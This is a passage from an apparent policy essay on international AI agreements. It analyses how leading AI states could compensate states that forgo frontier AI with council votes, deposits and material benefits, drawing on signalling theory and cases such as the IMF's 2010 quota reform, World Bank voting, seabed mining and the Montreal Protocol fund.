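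A better arrangement might give every state a vote in an assembly and reserve a small council for a few. The assembly would preserve some of the fair treatment that the other 90 states value, if it decided important matters. Oates (2023), in another review of *Ascending Order*, suggests that rising powers may want a just order as well as status, and points out that all three of Mukherjee's states criticised the principles behind the institutions they opposed. Fair treatment, unlike rank, does not lose value when more states receive it. For example, a rule that also binds the United States and China is worth no less to Kenya if it protects Peru too.

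Council seats could also rotate, and only states that had kept the agreement could be candidates. This would keep the seats scarce while giving many states a reason to comply. However, each state would have to forgo frontier AI continuously in return for a rank it held only occasionally.

Rank would be hardest to use as compensation with the states that would give up the most. The Washington Naval Treaty let Japan keep a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and so much of the strength on which its rank depended. A state that gave up frontier AI would have none, which is closer to what the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have required of India with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would look fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the leading states also stopped training larger models, but they would still have the best existing systems and the companies that built them.

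Mukherjee's theory suggests leaving a way for other states to join the leaders. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly does this, since states with significant power or leverage over AI could later join its Executive Council. But a state could gain that leverage by building up its AI industry before it signs. The nuclear treaty avoided this problem by recognising as nuclear powers only states that had tested before a date that had already passed, and India then refused to join. Leading AI states could instead admit members for what they contribute to enforcement, such as inspectors, chip tracking or independent safety tests. India made a similar argument in the 1950s, that geography should be a criterion for a place in the nuclear negotiations.

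## Why leading states offer voice and why recipients discount it

A seat on an AI council is worth much less if the leading AI states ignore the council. Those states might offer seats even if they planned to ignore the council, because they would give up very little. Forgoing states know this, so they are likely to discount the offer.

### Why voice is attractive to give

An AI council's staff, meeting rooms and perhaps inspectors would cost far less than a frontier cluster. A seat on the council would also do little to help a state build the AI it had agreed to forgo. Leading states can announce at a summit that others will have a say, and leave the voting rules for later.

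The United States and China could share votes on the council without losing control, because they would probably provide much of its budget and their companies would employ most of the people who understand the newest models. Other members could outvote the two governments but might have to rely on them for evidence. In *Testimony of Treasury Under Secretary for International Affairs Nathan Sheets* (2015), Sheets told a House subcommittee that investing in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the development banks lets the United States shape their policies. The Treasury was requesting $2.2 billion for the development banks to support more than $100 billion a year in assistance.

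In 2010, IMF members agreed to give emerging economies more votes. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew (2015), in *Secretary Lew Testimony*, urged Congress to recognise these economies' larger role "even as we maintain our leadership and veto position". The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) quotes a former American official at the Fund, who thought Washington wanted goodwill for taking the lead in correcting an unfair structure. A leading state loses little in exchange for such goodwill if the votes it gives up don't change the decisions it cares about most.

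### What a cheap offer reveals

Employers have a similar problem when they can't tell how good an applicant is. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers workers who are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer. Employers can use education to tell them apart even if it teaches nothing useful, but only if the better workers find it easier to get. If it is equally hard for everyone, all workers make the same choice, and the employer can only offer each of them a wage equal to the workers' average value.

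Suppose that a seat is worth $10 billion to a forgoing state if the leading state means to heed the council, and $1 billion if it does not. The forgoing state thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the leading state is sincere. A seat with no binding powers costs either kind of leading state almost nothing, so both would offer it, and the offer gives no information about which kind is making it. The seat is then worth

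0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7

Now suppose that the forgoing state asks for a vote that binds the leading state. A sincere leading state would lose a little from this, through delays and an occasional defeat. An insincere one would lose more, because it had planned to make those decisions alone. Both gain if others believe them, since forgoing states then ask for less money. In billions of dollars:

| | Sincere leading state | Insincere leading state |
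|---|---|---|
| Gain if others believe it | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of a binding vote | 2 | 8 |
| Net gain from offering one | 3 | −3 |

Only the sincere state offers the binding vote, so the forgoing state can value it at the full 10.

The forgoing state gets a binding vote worth 10 with a chance of 0.3, and otherwise a seat worth 1, so its average is still 3.7. But it now knows which kind of state it is dealing with. If it needed voice worth at least 6 to sign, it would refuse the seat from everyone, including sincere states, but accept the binding vote.

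A request separates the two kinds of leading state when

cost to a sincere state < gain from being believed < cost to an insincere state

In Spence's example, educated workers earn 1 more, and each unit of education costs weaker workers 1 and better workers half as much. Only better workers will therefore meet a requirement between one and two units, and a requirement just above one burdens them least. Forgoing states should likewise ask for the smallest commitment that an insincere state would refuse. If they ask for a commitment that costs even a sincere state more than 5, they will get no offer.

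The timing of the cost also matters. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes leaders who sink costs, by paying for something up front, from leaders who tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. A leading state that pays for a council's headquarters sinks costs, while one that agrees to binding votes ties its hands, because it loses most when it wants to do something the council forbids.

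Sunk costs can reveal sincerity if sincere states gain more from being believed than insincere ones do, but with AI they may gain less. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that an aggressive state would accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would, because it gains more from being left alone until its AI is ready. The same could be true of a leading state that wanted others to stop building AI so that it could dominate them. If being believed were worth 9 to such a state instead of 5, it would offer even the binding vote. The vote would then reveal nothing about the state's intentions, although it would still constrain the state if others could enforce it.

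In the earlier condition for acceptance, b is the share of the promised voice that a state expects to be real. It is 0.37 for the cheap seat and 1 for the binding vote. The state with a serious AI programme, which would value entirely real voice at $10 billion, would need a promise of at least about $60 billion in material benefits with the cheap seat, or about $50 billion with the binding vote. A sincere leading state could therefore save about $10 billion in promised benefits by offering the binding vote, which costs it $2 billion.

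### When cheapness does not matter

Recipients can discount voice too heavily, because an offer can be valuable to them even when the leading state gives up little by making it. For example, the council's rules could require a vote before a leading state cuts off foreign users of its models. A leading state that never planned a cut-off would give up little, but a country whose hospitals relied on the models would gain a lot. Signalling theory doesn't treat such an offer as suspicious, because the best signals require little sacrifice from a sincere state and a large sacrifice only from an insincere one.

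Recipients discount voice because they doubt what the leading state will do, and the fact that a seat is easy to grant matters only when it leaves that doubt in place. If the forgoing state saw a 0.9 chance that its partner was sincere, even the easily granted seat would be worth 9.1. A government with a long record of listening to its allies may therefore get almost full credit for an advisory seat, while a distrusted government would need to offer a binding vote.

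Some forms of voice also depend less on trust. If the council itself held the money or chips it allocated, its members could use their votes whatever the leading states intended. Recipients would then discount the offer mostly for the risk that the leading states would never put such a rule into effect.

An offer that is easy to make is not evidence of insincerity either, since sincere states make such offers too. A refusal to go further is more informative, but it can have an innocent explanation, such as when a government is willing to accept a binding vote but knows that its legislature would reject the treaty.

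### The IMF's promised votes

The IMF's 2010 reform is a good test because the United States gave up little and the recipients had to wait. Each IMF member's quota determines how much money it commits and most of its voting power. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner brokered the deal in October 2010 and gave assurances that Congress would approve it. The IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016) reports that the reform moved more than 6 per cent of quota shares, largely to emerging economies, and put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the ten largest members.

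The reform did not increase the total American commitment, because the United States could cut its pledge to a separate IMF fund by as much as its quota rose. The United States also kept its veto. The IMF's governors approved the package in December 2010, but three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, also had to accept a key part of it. With 16.75 per cent, the United States could block the reform alone, and in effect it did until Congress acted in December 2015. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the governors' vote.

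The offer was cheap and easy to announce but hard to deliver. In the model above, leading states break promises because they are insincere, but the Obama administration asked Congress to approve the reform in three successive budget requests and was probably sincere. Recipients must also consider whether a sincere government can get approval at home. If a leading state has a 0.9 chance of being sincere and a 0.5 chance of winning over its legislature, the chance of real voice is 0.45, and the seat is worth about 5 instead of 9.1. A binding vote doesn't solve this problem if it needs the legislature's approval. Forgoing states could protect themselves by delaying their own obligations until the voting rules take effect.

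Emerging economies promised money before they got the votes. In June 2012, during the eurozone debt crisis, China pledged $43 billion to the IMF; Brazil, Russia and India pledged $10 billion each; and South Africa pledged $2 billion, according to the G20 Research Group. Together, this was about a sixth of the $456 billion in pledges that the IMF (2012) announced. The five countries' leaders said in a note, BRICS (2012), that they were contributing "in anticipation" of full and timely implementation of the 2010 reforms.

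The pledges suggest that the five governments thought the American promise had some value, but are poor evidence of what the votes were worth. The governments also wanted to contain a crisis that they thought threatened the world economy, and the IMF could call on their money only after using much of what it already had. Much of the IMF's additional funding at this time came as loans, which lenders expect to get back. In the same note, the leaders asked their finance ministers to study pooling their reserves, so they were already exploring an alternative to relying on the Fund.

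China then founded a rival bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), and signed its founding memorandum with other states in October 2014. Morris counts 57 members at its launch, including some of the closest American allies. Lange and Miedema (2015) reported that Lew told lawmakers emerging economies were looking elsewhere because the United States had stalled a mild reform. However, Lew was trying to persuade Congress to approve the reform, so he had a reason to stress the harm from delay.

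The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, offers a better explanation of the AIIB. It points out that China wanted more capital for infrastructure, which the IMF does not finance. Congress had approved a similar reform of the World Bank in 2012, which made China its third-largest shareholder. If frustration over votes were the main cause, China would have had more reason to build a rival to the IMF, where its additional votes had stalled, than to the World Bank, where it had received them. China may still have been disappointed with third place, since it could lead a bank of its own.

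Recipients seem to have discounted the American promise more than the votes themselves. When Congress approved the reform, the People's Bank of China complained in *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress* of the "protracted delay" but said the reform would give emerging economies more voice. The bank had little reason to welcome votes it thought useless, though central banks rarely criticise a reform they helped negotiate.

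Another wait for quota reform has since begun. In April 2026, the IMF's main ministerial committee endorsed principles for future quota and governance reform, the IMF (2026) reported. The United States had still not ratified the previous round of quota increases, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the Fund and the World Bank. The next review cannot conclude until Congress approves money for the last one, the group noted in its wrap-up of the same meetings, Bretton Woods Project (2026). In September, BRICS finance ministers again asked for the increases "without further delay", according to The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026).

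Similar delays would do more harm in an AI agreement. The compute needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 180 over five years. A state that received its vote on the training threshold five years late would miss many of the decisions that made the vote valuable.

### Making an AI seat costly to grant

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. Two come from Fearon, and Quek developed the other two, instalment costs and reducible costs, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A state bears instalment costs later, whatever it does, and bears reducible costs up front but can recover them through its later behaviour. The table gives some of CSET's examples, each with a possible version for seats on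 an AI council.

| Kind of cost | CSET's example in AI | Version for an AI council |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Public commitments to test models | A binding vote, written into the leading state's own law |
| Sunk costs | Test and evaluation facilities | An independent laboratory where council members can test models |
| Instalment costs | Continuing to account for chips in data centres | Yearly payments for inspectors who answer to the council |
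| Reducible costs | More interpretable AI models | A deposit that the leading state keeps only while it respects votes |

In experiments, Quek found that each kind of cost could make a signal more believable when it was high, but that reducible costs could do so even when they were low. This is encouraging for deposits, although no experiment can reproduce stakes as large as control of frontier AI. A testing laboratory could be worth having even if it revealed nothing about the leading states' intentions, because it would give members better evidence when they vote.

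Vetoes would constrain an insincere leading state the most, since any holder could stop it from raising the training threshold. But if each of a hundred forgoing states had one, every change would need unanimity. A sincere leading state might lose more from this than it gained from being believed, in which case it would not offer the veto. A collective veto would constrain it less. At the IMF, major decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone and European countries can block them together. An AI council could use a similar rule and give the forgoing states slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes between them. The leading states could then change the threshold if a few forgoing states objected, but not if all of them did.

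A formal veto works only if the leading states respect it. Shared control of compute, through chips with the multiparty controls described earlier, relies on them less. Patell and Guest call measures that remove an option altogether "foreclosure guarantees". These would reassure other states only if those states knew that there were no secret data centres outside the system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that serious efforts could make it possible within a few years to verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres. One such scheme would combine special verification hardware with a data centre that the parties had checked together. Until such verification is possible, shared control would be another promise about the future, and forgoing states would probably discount it too.

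**Deposits** need less new technology. A leading state could place money or chips with an independent country and lose them if it left the agreement or overrode a vote. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips in a jurisdiction over which the United States has little control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, so the chips could stay there indefinitely. With an ordinary deposit, the leading state could wait until it got its money back and then break its promise. The host could destroy the chips after a violation, so the penalty would work even if the host could not use them.

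The deposit would have to be large. If a leading state would gain $8 billion by overriding the council and had an even chance of losing its deposit, it would need to deposit more than $16 billion, or about four clusters of 100,000 chips at $4 billion per cluster. If two years later the gain had doubled and the chips had lost half their value, the required deposit would be $32 billion but the old chips would be worth only $8 billion, so the state would have to add six new clusters. It might also be able to take the chips back by force, as Patell and Guest acknowledge. This would be harder if the host could destroy them quickly.

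Public promises alone would probably constrain a leading state only weakly. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if the United States appeared to benefit. Voters might care somewhat more about a promise to Canada or Japan. A law requiring the government to carry out the council's decisions would be stronger, since a president who wanted to ignore a decision would have to change the law or defy it openly. But passing such a law could take years, as the IMF reform suggests, and a later Congress could repeal it.

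Companies could also weaken the signal. If the United States promised to respect the council's votes while its AI developers lobbied against them or built data centres for larger models, foreign officials might not know which to believe. CSET notes that companies' interests may differ from their home governments', and that matching messages from both can make a commitment more credible. Leading states could therefore require their largest AI developers to sign the deposit agreement and put up some of the chips themselves.

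Forgoing states would not need to be certain that the leading state was sincere. Suppose the leading state promised the state with a serious AI programme $55 billion in material benefits. With the earlier figures, that state would value the promise at $33 billion and need voice worth another $7 billion. Even a seat that was easy to grant would be worth that much if the chance of sincerity were about two-thirds instead of 0.3. A modest deposit, a collective veto and a law passed before signing might together raise the chance to that level, even if an insincere state could offer any one of them.

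## Whether voice survives a shift of power

A leading AI state could sincerely intend to respect an AI council when it signs an agreement, but override the council ten years later, when its systems are much stronger and the other members have little bargaining power left. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot bind itself now. The problem affects promised money and chips as well as votes, so compensation has to be judged partly by how long it lasts.

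### Why a rising state cannot bind itself

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that no higher authority can make a state keep its promises once it has grown stronger. A declining state may therefore attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have gained by promising Austria-Hungary that it would show restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

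The problem is worse when what a state gives up is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. An AI programme resembles the islands, because a state that gives it up loses some of its power to insist on compensation. But such a state can refuse to sign and keep building, so it doesn't have to fight.

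*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces several versions of the commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power and derives a condition under which a bargain must fail. In a simplified two-period version with invented figures, a leading state and a forgoing state have $100 billion of benefits to divide in the first few years of an AI agreement and $400 billion in all the years afterwards.

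- If the forgoing state refuses and builds its own AI, it can secure $150 billion over both periods and the leading state can secure $270 billion. Their race wastes the other $80 billion.
- If the forgoing state signs, they waste nothing. But by the second period it has no frontier AI, and the leading state can secure $380 billion of the $400 billion by itself.

The leading state will pay no more than $20 billion in the second period, whatever it promised, because beyond that it would do better by breaking its word. In the first period it can hand over at most the whole $100 billion. The forgoing state can therefore count on at most $120 billion. It gets $150 billion by refusing, so it refuses, even though signing would have given the two states $80 billion more to share.

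In general, and ignoring the lower value of later benefits, the bargain fails when

gain in what the leading state can secure > what cooperation saves

Here the gain is 380 − 270 = 110 and the saving is 80.

Voice could make this bargain work if it reduced what the leading state could secure alone. If the council held some of the chips, a leading state that defied it might secure only $340 billion. The leading state could then credibly promise $60 billion in the second period, bringing the forgoing state's total to as much as $160 billion, enough for it to sign. A vote that the leading state can ignore without losing anything would still leave it able to secure $380 billion alone.

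Breaking a promise may also damage a state's reputation. If the leading state would lose at least $30 billion in trade and cooperation as a result, the bargain would be just possible. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if the parties have no technical means of stopping each other. But he says reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain.

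The parties could also move in smaller steps. If the leading state's gain of 110 came in two stages of 55, with a payment at each stage, neither gain would exceed the saving of 80, provided the saving stayed about the same. Forgoing states could give up the largest training runs first, receive payment, and then accept a lower threshold. This would work poorly if AI progress came in a sudden jump. Powell shows that bargaining over territory can similarly break down when one small concession, such as a mountain pass, greatly changes each side's odds of winning a war.

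A forgoing state would also keep more bargaining power if it could restart its programme whenever the leading state stopped compensating it. It might do this by keeping its engineers together and its data centres intact under inspection. But the faster it could restart, the less safety other states would gain from its restraint.

An agreement that also limited the leading states would slow the shift in power but might not stop it. As Finke points out, those states' developers would still find better data and algorithms under a cap on training compute.

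### Seats that outlasted power

Britain and France got permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945, when both still ruled large empires. They have kept the seats and the veto ever since. Removing either would require amending the UN Charter, and all five permanent members must ratify any amendment, so each can block its own removal. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil have campaigned together for permanent seats since the mid-2000s without success.

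Britain's and France's permanent seats on the UN Security Council have probably lost some of their influence. Neither country has cast a veto since 1989, though they may not have needed to, because the United States often blocks what they oppose and the threat of a veto can change a draft. A permanent seat can also change hands. The government in Taiwan held China's seat until 1971, when the General Assembly recognised Beijing as China's representative. Taiwan could not veto the change because it did not require amending the UN Charter.

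Voting power at the World Bank has also changed more slowly than economic power. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, trace the shares of votes through ten years of reform:

| | Before 2008 | After the 2018 reform |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.34% | 15.87% |
| China | 2.78% | 5.71% |
| Britain | 4.29% | 3.73% |
| France | 4.29% | 3.73% |
| India | 2.78% | 2.93% |
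| All "developing and transition" countries | 42.60% | 47.40% |

India still has fewer votes than Britain or France, although Vestergaard and Wade judge its economy to be larger than those two countries' economies combined. The last row of the table also makes the reform look better than it was, because the group includes rich countries such as South Korea and Singapore. High-income countries together hold more than 60 per cent of the votes, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank Shareholding Review must deliver a better deal for African governments*.

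Two rules explain much of this persistence. Each member has the right to buy enough of any new shares to keep its percentage, and issuing shares to change the balance requires 75 per cent of the votes. Former leading shareholders have also benefited from exceptions. The Bank's founding articles give the five largest shareholders a director each, and by 2010 China had risen to third place, leaving Britain and France tied for fifth. The board let both keep their own directors "solely as a temporary measure", and both still have them.

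China's share doubled, so growing power brought it more votes. But it remains under-represented, partly for political reasons. The United States opposes a large increase in China's votes, and Japan refuses to let China overtake it. Japan, an established leader, has therefore kept its rank at the expense of a newer one. A forgoing state would instead want protection for a member that becomes weaker than the leaders and may have been weak when it joined.

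### Members that were weak from the start

The World Bank's founders gave every member 250 basic votes, regardless of wealth. Members kept these votes, but the Bank issued new shares to some of them, and each share carried a vote. Basic votes fell from more than 10 per cent of the total to 2.8 per cent before reforms that began in 2008 partly restored their share. In a body with 1,000 votes, 100 of them basic, adding about 2,600 share votes would produce the same fall. A forgoing state should therefore ask for a fixed percentage of the votes, because a fixed number can come to give it almost no influence.

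Basic votes are now about 5.5 per cent of the total. In its 2025 review, the Bank considered raising them to 8 per cent. Since all 189 members get the same number of basic votes, this would have raised the combined voting share of the 25 low-income countries only from about 2 per cent to about 2.3 per cent.

The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) explains that the change needed 85 per cent of the votes, and that the directors found too little support for it or for issuing new shares. The next review is due in 2030.

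Instead, the directors agreed on a package of "voice" measures that required no extra money overall. It included training for board officials, five more secondment places at the Bank, and a working group on low-income countries. Proposals for another African director and for a double majority to choose the Bank's president failed. The agreed measures may help poor countries prepare for meetings, but they don't change what those countries can block.

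Slow reform has also protected some weak members. The Bank's formula for shares favours large economies, and 144 of the 189 members have more shares than it would give them. Many poor countries would therefore lose votes if the Bank applied the formula strictly, so the Bank exempts the smallest poor members from dilution. In 2018, this and other protections left 68 countries' voting power unchanged.

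But a country can keep its vote and still find it hard to use. The World Bank added a third director for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 to relieve the other two, who each represented more than twenty countries. Angola, Nigeria and South Africa share the new seat, and the other two directors still represent 23 and 22 countries. One director from a large developing country told Vestergaard and Wade that African colleagues often thank him for criticising American dominance, but dare not do so themselves because their countries depend on the Bank's goodwill.

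A vote also does little to preserve a particular benefit. In June 2026 the Bank's board dropped its goal of devoting 45 per cent of investments to climate projects, according to the World Resources Institute's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026). No country lost a vote, but the board needed only one decision to drop a goal that those votes had helped to secure. Changing the voting shares would have taken a large majority and probably years of talks.

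### The seabed bargain

Developing countries also kept their votes on seabed mining but lost a material benefit that had come with them, the right to obtain mining technology. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea placed minerals beneath international waters under an International Seabed Authority, with one vote for each member in its assembly. If the Authority's own mining company could not buy the technology it needed on the open market, private miners had to provide it on fair commercial terms. Developing countries that planned to mine had a similar right to technology.

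The United States refused to sign, mainly because of the mining rules, and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that ended the compulsory transfer of technology and the members' duty to fund the Authority's first mine. The agreement also gave groups of large consumers and investors the power to block decisions in the Authority's council, and reserved a council seat for the United States if it joined.

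The General Assembly approved this change by 121 to 0, with seven abstentions, so no developing country voted against it. Seabed mining looked unprofitable at the time, so the technology was worth little in the short run, and the concession helped bring in Germany, Japan, Britain and France. But the United States, whose objections had done most to shape the new terms, never joined because the Senate did not approve the treaty. The developing countries had given up the benefit without getting US participation.

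In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. Within a week The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary. In January 2026 the responsible US agency let companies seek permission for exploration and mining in a single application. The Authority, with about 170 members, had still not finished its own rules for commercial mining, so its members had received no mining royalties.

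The United States had never ratified the convention, so it did not break a treaty promise. The case is therefore better evidence about a leading state that stays outside an AI agreement than about one that joins and later leaves. As with the IMF's promised votes, forgoing states could delay their limits until both leading states had ratified, and they could refuse to give up promised benefits before then.

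### Blocking a body or leaving it

A leading state can also stop a body from working while remaining a member. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body used to hear appeals in trade disputes. WTO members appoint its judges by consensus, and the United States has blocked every appointment since 2017, under presidents of both parties. The body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. It still had no judges at the start of 2026, although 130 members had repeatedly asked for the vacancies to be filled.

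A government can easily escape a WTO ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States appealed, which left the rulings without legal force. Indonesia did the same after losing a case to the European Union over nickel exports, so weaker states can benefit from the breakdown too. More than fifty WTO members, counting the EU's states, have set up their own system of appeals, but the United States has not joined it.

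An AI council would be vulnerable in the same way if it needed consensus to appoint inspectors or judges. Giving every member a veto would make this kind of obstruction easier. To guard against this, the council's rules could keep officials in place until members agreed on successors.

In 2016 a tribunal under the Law of the Sea convention decided largely in favour of the Philippines in its dispute with China, the other leading AI state, over the South China Sea. China rejected the decision and continued to press its claims, but it did not leave the convention.

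The United States has gone further in some cases. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the UN's climate convention and 30 other parts of the UN system. Two weeks later, the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) took effect, a year after formal notice. The other members kept their votes but had a smaller budget to vote on. Expecting to lose American money, they had already cut the WHO's planned spending for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

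The power to block decisions does not guarantee that a leading state will stay in an institution. The United States kept its seats at the Security Council, the IMF and the World Bank, where it has a veto. It chose to leave the climate convention, although it could block decisions there too because the convention works by consensus. Its disagreement with the convention's purpose probably mattered more than its voting rights. A leading state that stopped believing in the dangers of AI might leave an AI council for the same reason.

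### What a leading state can take back

The forms of compensation differ in how a leading state could withdraw them and in how well they keep their value if it leaves them in place.

| Compensation | How the leading state could withdraw it | How fast | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash already paid | Freeze it, if its own banks or allies hold it | Days, or never if the recipient holds it safely | Falls with inflation |
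| Chips already delivered | Refuse repairs and replacements, or disable chips that have remote controls | Months or years, but possibly hours with remote controls | Falls as better chips appear |
| Remote access to models | Order companies to cut it off | Hours or days | Rises if the models improve |
| Promised share of profits | Stop paying or change the law | By the next payment | Rises or falls with profits |
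| Votes | Ignore them, block the body or leave it | At once if it ignores them, usually months or years if it leaves formally | Depends on what the body controls |

Cash is the most durable of these, but only if it is held beyond the reach of foreign governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves within days. A state that gave up frontier AI and kept its payment in dollars at an American bank would face a similar risk. It could instead spend the money on power stations or ports, which a foreign government cannot freeze.

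Promised payments lose much of their value even when the yearly risk that they will stop looks small. Suppose a leading state promises $1 billion a year for twenty years, and the forgoing state discounts later payments at 5 per cent a year. If payment is certain, the promise is worth $12.5 billion today. With a 5 per cent chance each year that payments stop for good, it is worth $8.2 billion, and with a 15 per cent chance, $4.2 billion. At the 15 per cent risk, the forgoing state should prefer $5 billion in cash now to a promise of $20 billion over twenty years.

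Cash paid in advance creates a commitment problem for the other side, though, because the recipient could take the money and restart its programme. An independent fund could hold the money and release it each year after inspectors confirmed that the recipient had kept its promise. This would prevent the leading state from taking the money back on its own and the recipient from collecting it all and leaving the agreement.

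Amendment rules can protect a state's seat on a council for generations, as they have for Britain and France on the UN Security Council, but the leading state can make that seat useless at any time by ignoring the council's decisions. A forgoing state should therefore bargain for control over something the leading state needs, such as chips in a third country, and for a rule that no one can reduce its share of the votes without its consent. It has to do this before it gives up its programme, while the leading state still needs its signature.

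How long voice lasts also depends on how much notice members must give before leaving. Finke recommends four months, which is fairly short, since about 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in one comparison require at least that much. Japan had to give two years' notice when it left the naval limits. Longer notice would make votes last longer, but would also slow members' response if an outsider began building frontier AI.

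An agreement could avoid some of this conflict by setting different periods for different duties. Members might be free to resume training after four months but have to maintain promised payments and model access for several years. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign energy investors, works somewhat like this, because a state that leaves must keep protecting existing investments for twenty years. Investors continued to bring claims against Italy after it left in 2016. A small country would find it much harder to enforce such a duty against the United States or China, so it would still need the money or chips to be held where neither could easily reach them.

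## Past bargains that offered both voice and material benefits

States have sometimes given up a technology, or the option to build one, in return for a mix of votes and material benefits. In 1990 developing countries won a fund and half the seats on its committee. India and China then agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. During the 1990s Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Ukraine limited or ended missile programmes and joined the group that controls missile exports. In 1995 states without nuclear weapons agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in exchange for stronger reviews and disarmament principles.

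### The ozone fund

CFCs are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to cut them and gave developing countries ten extra years. India and China stayed out. Both used few CFCs at the time, but by one estimate their share of world consumption would reach a third by 2008, so the agreement could not work for long without them.

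The 1987 Montreal Protocol acknowledged that developing countries would need help but did not specify an amount or set up a fund. It also provided for trade bans against countries that didn't join. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) argues that these bans gave countries that only imported CFCs a good reason to join. India and China had less reason, because they made their own CFCs and could have traded with each other and with any other country that stayed out.

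Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* reports, based on interviews with officials, that Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol. The State Planning Commission feared that joining would slow growth. The Ministry of Light Industry wanted to join because members would otherwise stop importing Chinese refrigerators made with CFCs. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the Protocol guaranteed financial and technical aid, and in 1989 China formally proposed a fund.

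The parties created one in London in June 1990. Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives the terms. The fund would have $160 million for three years, and up to $80 million more as other countries joined. It would pay "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of doing without the chemicals. Developing countries also got several kinds of voice:

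- **Equal seats.** Seven developing countries and seven others would run the fund through an Executive Committee, and the chair would alternate between the two groups each year.
- **A double majority.** If the committee could not reach consensus, a decision would need two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group.
- **A say over the limits.** The parties adopted the same voting rule for tightening the cuts. Under the old rule, the countries in favour had to account for at least half of total consumption, which favoured rich countries.
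- **A way out.** A developing country that could not comply because money or technology had fallen short could notify the secretariat. The others could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had met to decide what to do, again by double majority.

In the committee, equal seats mattered more than the double majority. Decisions need two-thirds of the fourteen votes, which means ten, so any five members could block one even without the double majority. The double majority lowers that number to four if they all belong to the same group. In the full meeting of the parties, the double majority now mainly protects the donors, because developing countries are 147 of the 198 parties and could otherwise reach two-thirds without any donor's vote.

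At the end of the London meeting, India's representative said that the original Protocol had discriminated against developing countries and that the new text met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese representative both promised to recommend it to their governments. At a meeting a year later, China announced that it would join and the parties raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991). India joined in 1992.

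### Whether money or votes moved India and China

Most of the evidence suggests that China joined for the money. Its ministries made aid a condition of signing, and Zhao and Ortolano call the fund the dominant incentive. China also joined without a seat on the first Executive Committee, whose developing-country members were Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela. It could expect a seat later, but evidently did not insist on having one before it joined.

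China's later behaviour suggests that votes were not enough when a limit became more costly. China had the same votes as before, but when Zhao and Ortolano wrote in 2003, it still had not ratified the 1992 amendments, mainly because its farmers had no proven substitute for the pesticide methyl bromide.

Yet developing countries did ask for control over the money. In London, several of them wanted the parties to run the fund directly through a committee, while a major potential contributor wanted the World Bank to finance the investments. They agreed that the Bank would manage investment projects under the committee's authority. DeSombre thinks the double majority helped convince each group that the other could not take over, even though votes were unlikely. The parties have almost always agreed without voting. According to an Ozone Secretariat record of talks in July 2026, a contested election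 to another committee might produce the first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's 40 years. An unused voting rule may still influence what members propose, but it is hard to tell how much.

The votes gave recipients a say over how to spend the fund but no power to make donors pay into it. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Chinese officials worried that donors would lose interest, and some specialists thought that donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had ratified. The way out probably protected recipients from this risk better than the votes did, because it tied their duties to the donors' money.

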